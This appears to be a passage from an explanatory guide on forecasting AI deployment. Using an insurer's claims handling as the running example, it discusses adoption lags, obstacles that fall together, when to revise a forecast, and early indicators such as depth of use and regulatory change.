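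A known lag can also narrow a forecast by ruling out some dates. If the insurer needs eight months for its trial and then twelve for regulatory approval, and has started neither by the end of 2026, it can't deploy before about September 2028, however good AI becomes. Once the capability exists, the forecaster no longer has to predict when it will arrive and can concentrate on the remaining steps, checking whether the insurer has begun its trial or applied for approval.

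Surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence of how long adoption will lag capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They interpret the later date as including deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption for both questions, so the 69-year gap is probably an effect of the wording.

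### Obstacles that fall together

Like Mokhtarian's model of telecommuting, the worked forecast multiplies its shares as if they were independent. If AI is profitable for half of a job's tasks and the law permits it for half, multiplying gives 25%. The true figure could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two halves overlap. It would be close to zero if the law reserved the best-paid work for licensed professionals, since that is often the work most worth automating.

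Multiplying can also understate adoption if one event can remove several obstacles at once. Suppose that managers, customers and regulators each normally accept AI for 20% of some kind of work, and that a crisis would raise each figure to 80%. If the chance of a crisis is 25%, the average for each group is 35%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 4%. But adoption would be 0.8% without a crisis and 51% with one, so the correct average is about 13%, roughly three times as high.

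In 2020, managers, employees and customers all had to accept telecommuting within the same few weeks. A severe labour shortage, or a court ruling that settles who is liable for AI's mistakes, could similarly lead several groups to accept AI at once. It is safer to forecast deployment separately with and without such an event, then weight the forecasts by their probabilities. The same method works for setbacks, since one serious accident could make managers, customers and regulators all more cautious.

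### When to revise

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. That observation would change a forecast of when AI reaches a given capability. A deployment forecast also needs observations that distinguish fast from slow adoption.

Suppose the forecaster gives fast adoption in claims handling a one in three chance. She puts the probability that insurers using AI will give it most of their suitable claims by 2030 at 80% if adoption is fast and 20% if it is slow. If this happens, she should double her estimate of the chance of fast adoption to two in three. News that more insurers have bought AI subscriptions should change her estimate much less, because she would expect that whether adoption is fast or slow.

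Depth of use, such as the share of work hours that AI assists, is therefore one of the most informative measures to watch. Economists expected that share to reach about 10% in the US in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If it passes 10% by 2028, they should raise their forecasts of use. They should raise their growth forecasts only if workers also produce noticeably more in those hours.

**Spending on reorganisation** is an earlier indicator, because it usually comes before deep use. If insurers keep buying AI but spend little on changing how they handle claims, the forecaster should lower her estimate of how deeply they will use it. But if drop-in agents make reorganisation unnecessary, use should deepen without it.

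Whether automating a task is profitable depends on the price of getting it done and checked, and computing is only part of that price. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that even with free data, free computing and very little engineering, firms that built their own computer vision systems would find it worthwhile to automate only 49% of vision tasks, measured by wages. The launch of a cheap service that many firms can share should therefore change a forecast more than another fall in chip prices.

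Rule changes can move a forecast suddenly, often before they take effect. If a regulator announces that from 2029 insurers may settle claims without a human decision, the forecaster can raise the permitted share from that year. She should also check whether insurers then start settling claims this way. If they don't, the rule was not the main obstacle, and her other estimates are probably too high.

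**New firms** can shorten the lag for a whole industry even if established companies don't change. Their share of new customers is a better early sign than their share of the whole market because it rises sooner. If insurers built around AI have much lower costs and still attract few customers, the forecaster should look for an obstacle outside the claims department, such as customers' reluctance to trust an unfamiliar company.
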